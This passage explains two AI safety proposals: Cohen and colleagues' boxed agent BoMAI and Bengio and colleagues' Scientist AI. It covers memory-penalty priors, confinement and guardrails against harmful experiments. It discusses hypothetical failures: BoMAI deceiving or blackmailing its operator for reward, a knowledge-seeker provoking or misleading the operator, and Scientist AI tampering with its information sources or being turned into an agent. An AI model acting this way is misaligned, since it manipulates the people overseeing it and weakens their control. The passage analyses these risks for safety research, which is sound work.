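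Cohen and colleagues favor the first kind of model by reducing the prior weight of models that use a lot of memory to simulate an episode. Memory use between episodes is unlimited, so a model can leave the outside world frozen while the door is closed and compute what happened there afterward. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must simulate those events during the episode, which takes more memory. If each extra bit of memory multiplies a model's prior weight by 0.01, five extra bits make that weight 10 billion times smaller.

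This works only if every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous feature needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues assume this but don't prove it. Under the assumption, the designer can set the penalty high enough to bring the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as they want. But the penalty also slows learning. If the true model needs 1,000 bits more memory than a crude one, BoMAI needs about 6,600 bits of evidence just to overcome the difference in prior weight.

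There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at neural networks for ten simulated control tasks and measured memory by the width of a network's widest layer. For tasks with two to eight variables, the smallest networks that performed better than the median had widths of 8 to 128. Two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so difficulty matters as well as size. As a next step, they suggest a more direct test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

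The proof also establishes nothing definite about BoMAI's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they call this argument "hand-waving". They also say that BoMAI is nowhere near practical, since it has to simulate the entire world many times.

Even a BoMAI with no outside goals could deceive its operator, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent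 the damage by doing nothing after he left the room.

The same room would only partly restrain a pure knowledge-seeker. If the agent counted only what it learned before the door opened, it would have no use for detectors or power outside. But the operator might be the most informative thing in the room, and the agent could gain information by provoking or misleading him to see how he reacted.

BoMAI's confinement also limits what it can learn. Its only information about the outside world comes from what people type, and it has no incentive to give up reward in one episode to learn something useful for the next.

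### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Its world model generates theories about the causes of what people have observed, and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. Its inference machine answers a question by estimating the probability of each possible answer, averaged over the theories.

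Bengio and colleagues' proposed Scientist AI keeps the knowledge-seeking agent's hypotheses and Bayesian updating but removes its planner, which makes it closer to Solomonoff induction. They argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They restrict the system's ability to affect the world and try to eliminate its goals. During training, the system adjusts its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next. If the design works as intended, the system has no future information to protect, so it has no reason to resist shutdown.

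Information gain comes in when scientists need new data. The Scientist AI would train a separate network to estimate how informative an experiment is, using imagined results. It picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to the current weights, and draws a result that the theory predicts. The network then learns from the value of

log₂ [probability of the result under that theory ÷ its average probability under all theories]

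For the 90% reliable test strip, with salt and sugar equally likely, this value is 0.85 bits when the strip is right and −2.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.53 bits, the same expected gain as before.

A generator then proposes experiments and is more likely to propose the more informative ones. Another instance of the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail by estimating whether each proposal could cause harm, and people carry out or simulate the experiments that pass.

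The generator isn't biased toward harmless experiments. Killing the wolves and enclosing them both yield 1 bit, so it could propose either equally often. The guardrail has to distinguish between them. It checks each proposal against several plausible interpretations of a safety rule and rejects it if the probability of violating any of them is above a threshold. But limiting the risk of each experiment doesn't limit the total risk. If 300 experiments each carry an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes it is 95%.

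The people who carry out the experiments are a second check, but approving a plan is different from choosing one. In their paper on Mentee, Cohen and colleagues say that having a mentor only block dangerous actions would be better than their own method if the mentor can recognize the risks. However, a mentor may never carry out a very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may still fail to recognize the danger when someone else proposes it. Scientists who review a machine's proposals face the same problem.

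Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that goals might still emerge. A system that tried to maximize its long-term accuracy might prefer answers that made the world more predictable. One that designed experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information gain. They propose asking for predictions about an imagined world where the system's answers have no effect, and excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

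They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, following the advice and feeding back the results. Proposing experiments and collecting data is a similar cycle. If a laboratory automatically ran every proposal, the whole arrangement would act much like an information-seeking agent with a short horizon, and only the guardrail and the people would limit its experiments.

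The proposal is a research plan, not a tested system. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only in specialized fields, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to produce. Their strongest safety claims apply as computing power approaches infinity, while a real inference machine would only approximate the right probabilities.

The Scientist AI could learn about any subject people gave it data about, but it would learn more slowly than an agent with its own laboratory. It would also never get the results of experiments that the guardrail wrongly rejected. If it scored experiments one at a time, people would have to recognize the value of preparatory steps, such as building an instrument.
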